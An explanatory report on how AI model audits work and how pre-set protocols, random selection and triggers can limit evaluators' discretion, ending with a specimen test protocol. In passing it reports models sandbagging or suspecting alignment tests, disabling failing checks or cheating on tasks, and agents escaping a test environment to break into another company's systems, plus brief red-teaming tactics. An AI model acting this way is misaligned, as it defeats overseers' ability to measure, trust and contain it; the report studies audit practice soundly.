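# Standardised protocols and pre-set triggers in AI model audits: how they limit evaluators' discretion

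## What an AI model audit is and where the evaluator has to choose

In an AI model audit, someone other than the team that built a model examines the model, or the practices of the company that made it (the developer), against stated claims or criteria. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the tests and judges the results, and is called an "auditor" when the task is to verify claims against criteria. Audits cover the model's capabilities, such as whether it could write a working cyberattack or guide a novice through making a pathogen; the safeguards around it, such as refusals and filters; and the developer's safety claims, for example that it followed its own release procedure.

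Developers test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which company teams assess capabilities and then mitigations, with outsiders supporting either stage. The outsiders include non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge and skills in biology. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs attack safeguards, and the consultancy Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Definitions of "audit" vary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for third-party work that draws on non-public information, and do not count a company's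 internal audit department as independent.

Audit results help developers decide when and how to release a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer may add restrictions for the general public if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, and may disclose the behaviour or postpone the launch if a model lies or takes on unassigned tasks. The model may be tested, fixed and retested several times before the decision. Outsiders can also read the results in the system card, a report that developers often publish with a new model.

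### One audit, from claim to publication

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and hires an outside evaluator to check. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three stages: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. The evaluator faces five choices in the development stage, before anyone runs a test.

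The evaluator has to decide what the *claim* means, including which networks count as well defended, whether a hint from the user counts as human help, and whether a partial intrusion counts as breaking in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, addresses this in its guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls on evaluators to define precisely what the test measures and list openly what it leaves out.

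The evaluator also has to choose which *model version* to test. Testing the launch candidate with its filters on helps show how the public product would behave, while testing without filters helps show what a user could do after getting round them. SecureBio requests both kinds of version, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate of that OpenAI model and a variant labelled "railfree".

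*Access* ranges from black-box (send inputs, read outputs) through gray-box (a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning) to white-box (the model's weights and internal activations). How much is enough depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could access. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the response to one input as the response to another. These were simulations, mostly on small classifiers, so which factors helped most matters more than by how much. A real case is consistent with this. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, quotes METR's warning that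 its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", or a model underperforming on purpose.

The evaluator must also choose the *tasks*. A public benchmark allows comparison with earlier models, but its answers may have been in the new model's training data, or it may be so easy that every strong model scores near the top. The evaluator also chooses the *harness*, the software around the model in a test (its tools, memory, instructions and retry rules), and how much *effort* to put into elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's strongest performance. A poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless, but the search for a better one can go on for as long as the budget lasts.

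When collecting evidence, the evaluator has to choose the *number of runs*. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, even at the setting that should remove randomness, so a single run is weak evidence. How the evaluator combines the runs matters as much as how many there are. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a given intrusion, its average score is 20%, but the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliable the model is, while the second indicates what a patient attacker could get from it.

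*Scoring* requires a judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model working from a written marking scheme. The International Network advises evaluators to check an AI judge against human judgments on a representative sample. The *treatment of odd runs* is harder to settle. A model may find the solution file in the test environment, disable a failing check or refuse the task. The provider may also serve a degraded version of the model without notice. Evaluators can count such runs as successes, count them as failures or discard them. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three results, depending on how it treated such runs.

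The remaining choices concern how to judge and report the evidence. A *threshold* is the value of a measurement at which some consequence follows, though developers often write theirs in words. One of two alternative conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert assessment when it applied the test to its model Astra. The evaluator also has to choose the *wording of the conclusion*. "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of black-box testing" is a much weaker statement than "the model lacks this ability", though both could follow the same results. The last choice is *publication*, which can cover all of the findings, a summary, or nothing. Canada's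 government proposes maximum transparency as the default in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada).

If each of these eleven choices had only two defensible answers, there would be 2,048 different audits of the same claim.

### Who holds each choice

The division below is typical of outside audits under voluntary agreements, though contracts differ.

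| Choice | Who usually decides |
|---|---|
| Claim | Developer states it; evaluator makes it measurable |
| Model version | Developer, on the evaluator's request |
| Access, including time | Developer |
| Tasks | Evaluator |
| Harness and effort | Evaluator, within the settings and usage limits the developer allows |
| Number of runs | Evaluator, within time and budget |
| Scoring | Evaluator |
| Treatment of odd runs | Evaluator, sometimes after asking the developer what happened |
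| Threshold | Developer, in its own safety policy |
| Wording of the conclusion | Evaluator in its own report; developer in the system card |
| Publication | The contract; the developer can often withhold confidential material |

The evaluator has less discretion than this table suggests, because the developer's choices constrain the evaluator's. Under its published rules, SecureBio controls its methods, analysis and write-up, and developers may ask it to remove only confidential business information. Those rules build on AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators, according to which an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five before the release of Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four, according to NPR, which cites the organisation's own disclosure. The limited time reduced the number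 of tasks without OpenAI having to intervene in their selection.

The outside inquiry into a 2026 security breach was even narrower. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

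### Why limit discretion, and with what

Discretion is the freedom to choose between permissible actions when the rules do not determine which one to take. An evaluator exercises it when deciding that a borderline run counts as a failure, but not when falsifying a score, which is not permissible. There are three separate reasons to limit discretion, and they are easy to confuse.

Bias or pressure can affect evaluators' choices. Evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this can discourage findings that might harm the relationship. METR has acknowledged that it has this incentive. It takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but says that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage cordial relations with the companies. Evaluators who work for a developer face more direct pressure when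 a launch date is near and their colleagues want a sign-off.

Two careful, well-meaning teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they assume different attackers and use different marking schemes and harnesses. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators differ in these ways, and that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. A developer that picks its own evaluator can therefore pick a more lenient standard, even if every evaluator is honest.

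The remaining reason is that evaluators make choices after seeing the results. If the model in the example scores just over the threshold, the evaluator may then notice that several successful runs looked odd. Excluding them may be right. But if the score had been just under the threshold, the same evaluator might never have looked at those runs, so the errors tend to push results below the threshold. This can happen even when the evaluator has no stake in the outcome and applies the same marking scheme every time.

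Three instruments limit these freedoms. A written protocol specifies what the evaluator tests, how and how often, how the scoring works, and what follows from the results. It mainly addresses inconsistency. It also guards against choices made after the results are known if the evaluator deposits a dated copy before seeing any data, a practice called pre-registration. Random selection uses chance to pick which records, systems or test items to inspect, so neither side can steer the inspection towards the tidy ones. A pre-set trigger is a condition, written down before the results are known, that requires a named action when it is met, such as stopping training or allowing release. It mainly limits discretion when commercial pressure is highest. In 2024, Stein and colleagues urged developers to tie specific audit results on quantified scales to actions defined in advance.

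None of the three can replace the others. Even a perfectly consistent scoring rule doesn't help if the developer chose which model to submit, and a trigger with a precise threshold can still depend on a score that the evaluator recently adjusted.

### Laws and accords that call for audits

The rules now in place say a good deal more about whether an audit should happen than about how to conduct one.

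The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The Code demands that evaluations be valid and reproducible, which sets a standard of quality without prescribing a method. It is looser on access, calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

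Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the annual independent audits it requires begin on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits check whether a large developer complies with the Act, so they need not include new tests of a model. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements on access, reporting, retention and publication, but no test method. New York's amended RAISE Act and California's SB 53 impose similar transparency duties but no audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

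Two further California bills from 2025 deal with who may audit. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-designated private bodies certify AI developers and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, but neither specified how to test a model. The FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal, and Goyal and colleagues report that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's account of the accord mentions no prescribed method, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports include. The eleven choices therefore remain roughly as the table shows them.

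### How far AI audits fall short of other industries

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and compared it with aviation, nuclear power, food safety, consumer products and financial auditing. Test windows for AI models rarely exceeded a few weeks and were often only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. Most evaluators had only black-box access, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Audits assessed systems at one point in time, though developers went on changing them, and few audits examined how the company made its decisions. The whole field probably had a few hundred dedicated staff. The four days for Astra suggest that test windows, at least, have not lengthened since.

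The comparison needs some care because several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends, and because the older industries are imperfect examples, as the paper acknowledges. It cites Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer, and Enron, whose auditors depended heavily on large clients. Financial auditors can also follow procedure closely and still miss a systemic problem.

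The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much trust an audit deserves. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume early investment.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests; glaring gaps in documentation | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
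| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

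The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It places the best existing audits at AAL-1, where the evaluator accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. A stricter protocol does not raise an audit's level, because an evaluator who follows a fixed script for three weeks with black-box access still has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

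## Which decisions to fix in advance and which to leave to judgment

A protocol could settle all eleven choices before testing begins, or none of them. Lawmakers also have to choose how much to fix in advance. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" is a standard, because a court works out what it means after the police have stopped somebody. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of this choice, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while courts give a standard its content afterwards.

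An audit protocol can contain both rules and standards. "Run each task ten times" is a rule, and "run each task often enough to support the conclusion" is a standard. Both can be written before testing begins, but only the rule fixes the number of runs in advance. A long protocol made up of standards therefore limits the evaluator very little.

### When a rule is worth writing

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right answer for cases that have not yet arisen. It takes less work to apply, because nobody has to work out the answer again. Kaplow's argument therefore depends largely on how often the case comes up. If writing the rule takes extra work *W* and each use saves *s*, the rule saves work overall across *n* cases when *n* × *s* is greater than *W*. The cases also have to be similar enough for one answer to suit them.

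To take invented figures, suppose a detailed marking scheme for cyber tests takes 60 more working days to write than a general instruction to score sensibly, and saves four days of deliberation per audit. The scheme breaks even after 15 audits, which must all happen within a year if new models make it obsolete by then. An evaluator that does six audits in that year would spend more time on the scheme than it saves, but three evaluators that do six each and share the scheme would save time overall. This is an argument for common protocols even if every evaluator is competent and honest.

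AI audits recur because developers keep releasing models, and evaluators need to check whether the new ones can help with cyberattacks or pathogens. But models change within months, so rules about them soon go out of date. A set of tasks that separated strong models from weak ones last year may no longer do so. Other parts of a protocol last much longer. The number of runs needed for a given precision depends on statistics and on how much the scores vary, and a rule about who may see the results early has little to do with what models can do. It makes sense to keep these parts in the main protocol and put the task list in an annex with its own version number and review date.

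Rules fixed in advance can be detailed, although people often object that they are crude. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A single pass mark for all kinds of attacker may stop some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones, but that problem comes from too little detail. Before the first run, the protocol could set one pass mark for help given to novices and another for help given to professionals. More detailed rules take more work to write and learn. Leaving the decision until later doesn't guarantee a finer judgment, since an evaluator with two days left may well fall back on a single cut-off.

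Rules also tell people in advance what they must do. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. A developer that knows it must supply a version of its model without filters can have one ready on the first day. But knowing the test questions in advance would help it train the model on them, so it is safer for evaluators to announce procedures than tasks. A standard that leaves the evaluator to decide what "well-defended" means after testing gives the developer a strong reason to argue the point then, using facts about its systems that only it knows.

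### Formulas against experts

The cost argument would matter less if expert judgment were much more accurate than a rule. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two, on subjects from medical diagnosis to whether offenders would commit further crimes. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information mentally. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation or table, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

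Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which is still a reason to use the formula if it is cheaper and treats everyone the same. The difference in accuracy remained when the experts had more experience.

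According to later reviews, people are good at collecting information but weaker at combining it. This suggests that an AI audit should leave individual readings to experts and combine them with a formula chosen in advance. A security specialist can read the record of a run and recognise that the model has found a real flaw in a program, even though what counts as a real flaw is hard to specify beforehand. The formula should then turn forty such readings into an overall rating of "low" or "high".

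This evidence applies only partly to AI audits, because the researchers in those studies could check each prediction against an outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. They could also base their equations on many earlier patients. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models with known ratings and known harm. A fixed rule for combining audit scores will treat like cases alike, but no one has shown that it predicts danger 10% better than an expert panel would. An equation fitted to last year's models might also fit this year's badly.

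### Discretion among California's water regulators

Evidence for leaving some decisions to judgment comes from fines for water pollution. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, examined how California's regional water boards fine sewage treatment plants that breach their permits. State policy sets a detailed method for calculating fines, with a minimum of $3,000 for each serious or frequently repeated violation. Within that method, the boards' staff decide how much weight to give factors such as negligence or the operator's ability to pay, and board members can then change the amount. The final fine differed from the staff's figure in 24% of penalty actions between 2009 and 2015.

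Similar violations had quite different consequences. In a sample of 15,827 violations, the nature of the violation, the plant's recent record, the weather and the date together explained about 17% of the variation in whether a board imposed a fine. Adding the characteristics of the plant and its surroundings raised this to about 25%, and adding the regional board raised it to 40%. One might conclude from these figures alone that whether a plant was fined depended heavily on which officials it faced.

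Kang and Silveira built a model to find out whether the officials or the plants accounted for the differences. In the model, the regulator sets a schedule of fines for each plant and the plant then decides how hard to try to comply. The regulator knows the range of compliance costs the plant might face, but not its actual cost. It picks the schedule that minimises the sum of compliance costs, environmental damage and the expense of imposing fines, as it perceives them.

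The researchers estimated how plants respond to fines by studying a change in the mid-2000s, when a new computer system and a statewide enforcement office made fining easier. The chance of a fine within four years of a violation doubled from 42%, and violations became less frequent. There was little sign that compliance costs had changed, so the researchers could infer from the plants' behaviour how they weighed fines against the effort of complying. Differences in compliance costs explained most of the disparity in fines. Giving every plant a regulator with median preferences would have narrowed the spread of fines by only 11%, and the data are also consistent with no change.

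The researchers then simulated two limits on discretion. With a single schedule of fines for all plants, violations would fall by 6% and total fines would rise by 1%. However, some plants would violate more often, including large plants and those in counties where most voters had supported a bond for water projects. Regulators tend to see more benefit in compliance by such plants. Schedules tailored to each plant could achieve the same 6% reduction with 2.5% less in fines, which matters because fines take staff time to impose.

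The other simulated limit let schedules vary between plants but required the same fine for every violation by a given plant, so the boards could no longer raise the fine per violation when a plant committed many. Violations would again fall by about 6%, but total fines would rise by 16%. To keep violations at their existing level instead, the boards would have to impose 10% more in fines.

The strength of this evidence for discretion depends on the model's assumption that regulators understand the plants' costs and make full use of that knowledge. Under that assumption, limiting their choices can only raise the total cost they are trying to minimise, so the simulation only estimates by how much. The 1% rise in fines and the increase in violations at plants that the boards classify as a high threat to water quality are both within the margin of error. The estimate for large plants is firmer.

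Kang and Silveira also infer regulators' preferences from their conduct, so they could mistake laxity or corruption for a considered view that a violation does little harm. To set an upper limit on this problem, they simulated a regulator that values compliance very highly everywhere and can impose fines at almost no cost. Violations fell by 51% and fines rose by 77%. They warn that the assumptions are extreme, but the results are consistent with a good deal of bad discretion alongside the useful kind.

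### Why the two findings are compatible

In a typical prediction study, the variables are known and the only question is how to combine them. An equation does this consistently, whereas an expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next. A regulator setting a fine, however, may know things that a statewide schedule leaves out, such as that a plant serves a small town without the expertise to apply for a grant. Targeting inspections also depends on local knowledge. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator in Gujarat, India, caused three times more pollution abatement than the same number assigned at random.

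Judgment is worth using when the unwritten information it draws on is valuable enough to outweigh the inconsistency it introduces. This is not always the case. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, experts did relatively worse when their material included clinical interviews, which contain many details that forms don't record. An evaluator's strong impression after a week with a model could mislead in the same way.

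A sufficiently detailed rule could also have achieved some of the gain in California without discretion, because the tailored schedules that saved 2.5% varied with recorded facts about each plant and its area. The case for judgment is strongest for what nobody could record in advance, which is common in AI audits. A tester may notice that a model keeps failing because its browser has crashed, or that it has solved the hard part of an intrusion and stopped one trivial step short. The protocol can let the tester identify such problems, but require a written note before anyone computes the total score and specify what happens next, such as a repair and a rerun.

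### Repeatable audits and open-ended ones

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose: to confirm the developer's findings, to check their robustness by other methods, or to supplement the developer's staff and expertise. How much discretion evaluators should have depends on the purpose.

An assessor can confirm a developer's results by replicating them, which means rerunning the tests with identical prompts and scoring. Assessors more often repeat only selected results, such as surprising ones or those close to a threshold. Discretion interferes with replication because an assessor who improves the prompts may learn something useful but can no longer say whether the developer's number was right. Replication also requires a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which the Forum admits are often difficult to obtain. Since a model's answers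 vary between runs, the assessor also needs to decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to replicate.

Repeating a test faithfully reproduces its flaws. If a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the goal is to find a hidden file, measures skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks, replicating it will not correct the problem. The Forum therefore includes two kinds of review under confirmation. A methodology review examines whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and a holistic review follows the developer's reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Both rely on expertise, and the Forum accepts that different reviewers can reach different conclusions in a holistic review. A checklist would help with familiar errors, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but it would not replace a reviewer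 who knows how real intrusions work.

Robustness assessments depend on the assessor's freedom to choose methods. In open-ended work, assessors use methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor", such as METR's own task suites or Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming. In adversarial testing, they try to break the safeguards, perhaps by wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation or by writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this can expose weaknesses that tests agreed beforehand would miss. Listing the attacks in a protocol would make them much less useful, because the developer could block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

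Letting teams choose their own attacks makes the results harder to compare. If one team breaks a safeguard in an afternoon and another fails after two weeks, the difference may lie in the teams. A successful attack is solid evidence that the safeguard can fail, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it will hold. The protocol can still specify what counts as a successful attack, how many hours the team gets and what it must record, while leaving the choice of attack to the team.

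Supplementation is barely an audit. A biologist who designs a special test for a developer's own team is adding to the developer's work, and nobody needs to be able to repeat the test.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness work added for models closer to it. But the estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests understate the model's capabilities, the outside assessor may repeat the faulty measurement. A few days of open-ended testing in every audit would be a sensible precaution, even for models that look weak.

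### Sorting the choices

*Fixing* a choice means settling it in writing before the results are known. *Bounding* it means setting a minimum or a range and letting the evaluator choose within it. Leaving it *open* means letting the evaluator decide and record what they did and why.

Four questions help to determine whether a decision should be fixed in advance. The first is whether it recurs, since a recurring decision is worth writing a rule for. The second is whether someone can check compliance, because a rule that nobody can check restrains only conscientious people. The third is whether anyone gains from skewing the decision, which is a stronger reason to fix it in advance. The fourth is whether the right answer goes out of date quickly, in which case a fixed answer may do harm.

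The reasons for fixing a decision in advance can conflict with the reasons for leaving it to judgment. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from weak elicitation, which seems to be a reason to fix the harness in advance. But a harness fixed in spring may limit what a model tested in autumn can do, and so produce the low score the developer wanted. Requiring a minimum level of elicitation effort and letting evaluators do more addresses both problems better than a script does. When the temptation to skew a decision is strong and its content goes out of date quickly, the protocol can specify who will revise the content and on what date.

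The table is this report's synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. Tasks have two rows because evaluators need stable tasks to compare models and fresh ones to search for unknown weaknesses.

| Choice | Does the case recur? | Can compliance be checked? | Who gains from bending it? | How fast does it go out of date? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Often, with new wording | Yes, once it is in writing | Developer, by narrowing it | Slowly | **Fix** for each audit |
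| Model version | Every audit | Only with developer records or deeper access | Developer | The rule slowly, the version in weeks | **Fix** which versions are due and when changes require a retest |
| Access and time | Every audit | Easily | Developer | Moderately, as methods change | **Bound**: set a minimum and let the evaluator request more |
| Tasks for comparison | Every audit | Yes | Developer, through easy or familiar tasks | Within months | **Fix** for each version of the protocol, with a review date |
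| Tasks and attacks for exploration | Rarely in the same form | Only through records of the work | Developer, if it can steer them | Very fast | **Open** |
| Harness and effort | Every audit | Hours and spending, yes; skill, hardly | Developer, through weak effort; evaluator, through lower cost | Within months | **Bound**: set a minimum effort and no maximum |
| Number of runs | Every audit | Easily, from logs | Anyone who would like to stop at a convenient result | Slowly | **Fix** |
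| Scoring | Every audit | Yes, by rescoring a sample | Either side, in borderline cases | Moderately | **Fix** the marking scheme |
| Treatment of odd runs | Known types do | Partly, from logs | Anyone who prefers one result | Fast, as new behaviour appears | **Bound**: fix known types and judge new ones before seeing their effect on the total |
| Threshold | Every audit | Yes, if it is a number | Developer, near a launch | Moderately | **Fix** before the results, with a set date for revision |
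| Wording of the conclusion | Every audit | Required content, yes; emphasis, hardly | Developer; also an evaluator that wants more work | Slowly | **Bound**: require access, time and limits to be stated, and leave the argument free |
| Publication | Every audit | Easily | Developer, by withholding bad results | Slowly | **Fix** the default and the permitted exceptions |

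## Writing the test protocol and fixing it before the results are known

A protocol sets out these choices as clauses that a second team could follow. The example protocol below uses the earlier case of the developer whose new model supposedly cannot break into a well-defended network, and all its figures are invented. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure how much work a model may put into a task.

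| Clause | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given one written instruction and no further human help, the model cannot gain administrator control of a simulated company network with current patches and monitored logins. Partial intrusions do not refute the claim. |
| Model version | Build 4.1.7, without filters. Any change to the weights or standing instructions restarts the test. |
| Access | 20 working days, with the model's written reasoning for every run. |
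| Harness | The evaluator's agent program, version 2.3, with a terminal, a browser and automatic summaries of long sessions. |
| Effort | At least 50 million tokens available per attempt, and ten staff days on improving prompts. The evaluator may do more and reports the result separately. |
| Tasks | 40 simulated networks: 2 for first experiments, 28 for tuning, 10 unopened until the final test. |
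| Runs | 30 attempts on each of the 10 final networks. |
| Exclusions | The evaluator reruns an attempt if the simulated network crashes and counts every other attempt. |
| Analysis | The number of networks taken at least once, and the average success rate with a 95% confidence interval. One network taken refutes the claim. |
| Reporting | All results and settings, and every departure from this text, within 30 days of the last run. |

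The 300 final attempts could use 15 billion tokens between them, so the two sides should settle who pays before they sign a contract.

### What each clause guards against

A precise claim is of little use if the tasks measure something else. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The questions turned out to be about facts concerning AI models and tested no safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Tasks on the right subject can also be faulty. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues found that one benchmark counted empty responses as successes, and that flaws in task setup or scoring can misstate an AI agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

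The specimen protocol holds back ten networks until the final test because prompts tuned on the final tasks may work only on those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though the number of items in each set usually matters more than the percentages.

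The *model version* clause matters in practice. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and this left no sycophancy results for Gemini.

An evaluator's access to a model can change what a reassuring result means. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found at least moderate signs, not visible in the answers, that the model suspected an alignment test. It found none in the comparison condition, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

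Gringras measured the effect of the *harness* by putting the same questions to six leading models directly and through three harnesses. The main study scored 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. One harness gave the model simple tools and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts and sent them to the model in separate calls, which lowered the share from 75.9% to 68.6%.

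Much of that drop seems to come from the harness removing information, because the separate calls rarely included the answer options of multiple-choice questions. When Gringras restored the options for five models on 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The average also combines losses and gains. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Opus was also the main model used to build the test software, so an independent replication would be valuable. Without Opus, the overall drop is 5.6 points.

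The format of the questions can even change which model looks safest. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, Gringras gave five models 70 sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On multiple choice, GPT-5.2 led, resisting the user's view 57% of the time against 42% for Opus. On the open-ended version, Opus led by 75% to 60%. The scoring also differed, with a program extracting the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marking the open-ended ones. Format alone may therefore not explain the reversal, and the results are weak evidence of which model is less sycophantic. But an evaluator who saw both sets of results before choosing a format could decide which model ranked first.

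The *effort* clause can decide whether a capability appears at all. OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% in a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and that results were still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI does not specify whether the 59% is relative or in percentage points. AISI describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low cap affects the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a claim about serious attacks. But only about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks required more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

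The *number of runs* determines how likely the test is to detect a rare success. If a model can take over a given network in 5% of independent attempts, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of including a success, and thirty have about a 79% chance. *Exclusions* can matter as much. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR disqualified successes achieved by cheating.

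For the *analysis* clause, Gringras borrowed a method from clinical trials called equivalence testing. The researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, here two percentage points either way. The results count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. This suits audits, which often have to show that a danger is absent, because a small or noisy test can miss a real difference. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for the tool-using harness and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Both would have failed with a one-point margin, so anyone free to set the margin after seeing the results could have chosen either verdict. The verdict applies to the average of four benchmarks. When the benchmarks were taken separately, only four of the 12 comparisons between a harness and direct questioning met the test.

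Many published results omit the settings that a *reporting* clause would require. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had no other party's figure for comparison.

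### Registration, commitments and deviation logs

An evaluator can change a protocol stored on their own computer without anyone else noticing. The simplest remedy is to deposit it in a public archive that records the date and keeps old versions. Gringras used the Open Science Framework, where researchers in many fields register their plans. An evaluator can also send the protocol to a third party, such as a government institute. The International Network regards pre-registration as best practice and recommends that evaluators prepare the experiments and draft the results report before they start setting up the model.

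Evaluators learn how to test a model partly by testing it, so it is hard to fix the whole protocol in advance. They can instead fix it in two steps. They first register the claim, the minimum effort, the analysis and the rules for tuning. After tuning, they register the exact prompts and settings, and only then open the final tasks. The International Network also asks for a record of every iteration, including what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Without this record, an outsider cannot tell how many configurations the evaluator tried.

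Some protocols have to stay secret until the test is over because they contain the final tasks or hazardous biological details. A cryptographic commitment can fix the text without revealing it. The evaluator should add a long random number to the file, run the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing a single comma would produce a different string. When the evaluator releases the file after the test, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely wordings and test each guess against the string.

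An evaluator could get around commitments by making them for five protocols and later revealing only the one that gave the best result. A numbered register would prevent this if evaluators had to eventually reveal every entry, either to the public or, for material that must remain secret, to a trusted third party.

Evaluators will still sometimes need to depart from the protocol. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure for AI evaluations in which teams register their plan but may revise it if they document and justify each deviation. A useful log entry would give the date, the clause, the change, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the results. Where possible, it would also give the result under both the old and the new rule.

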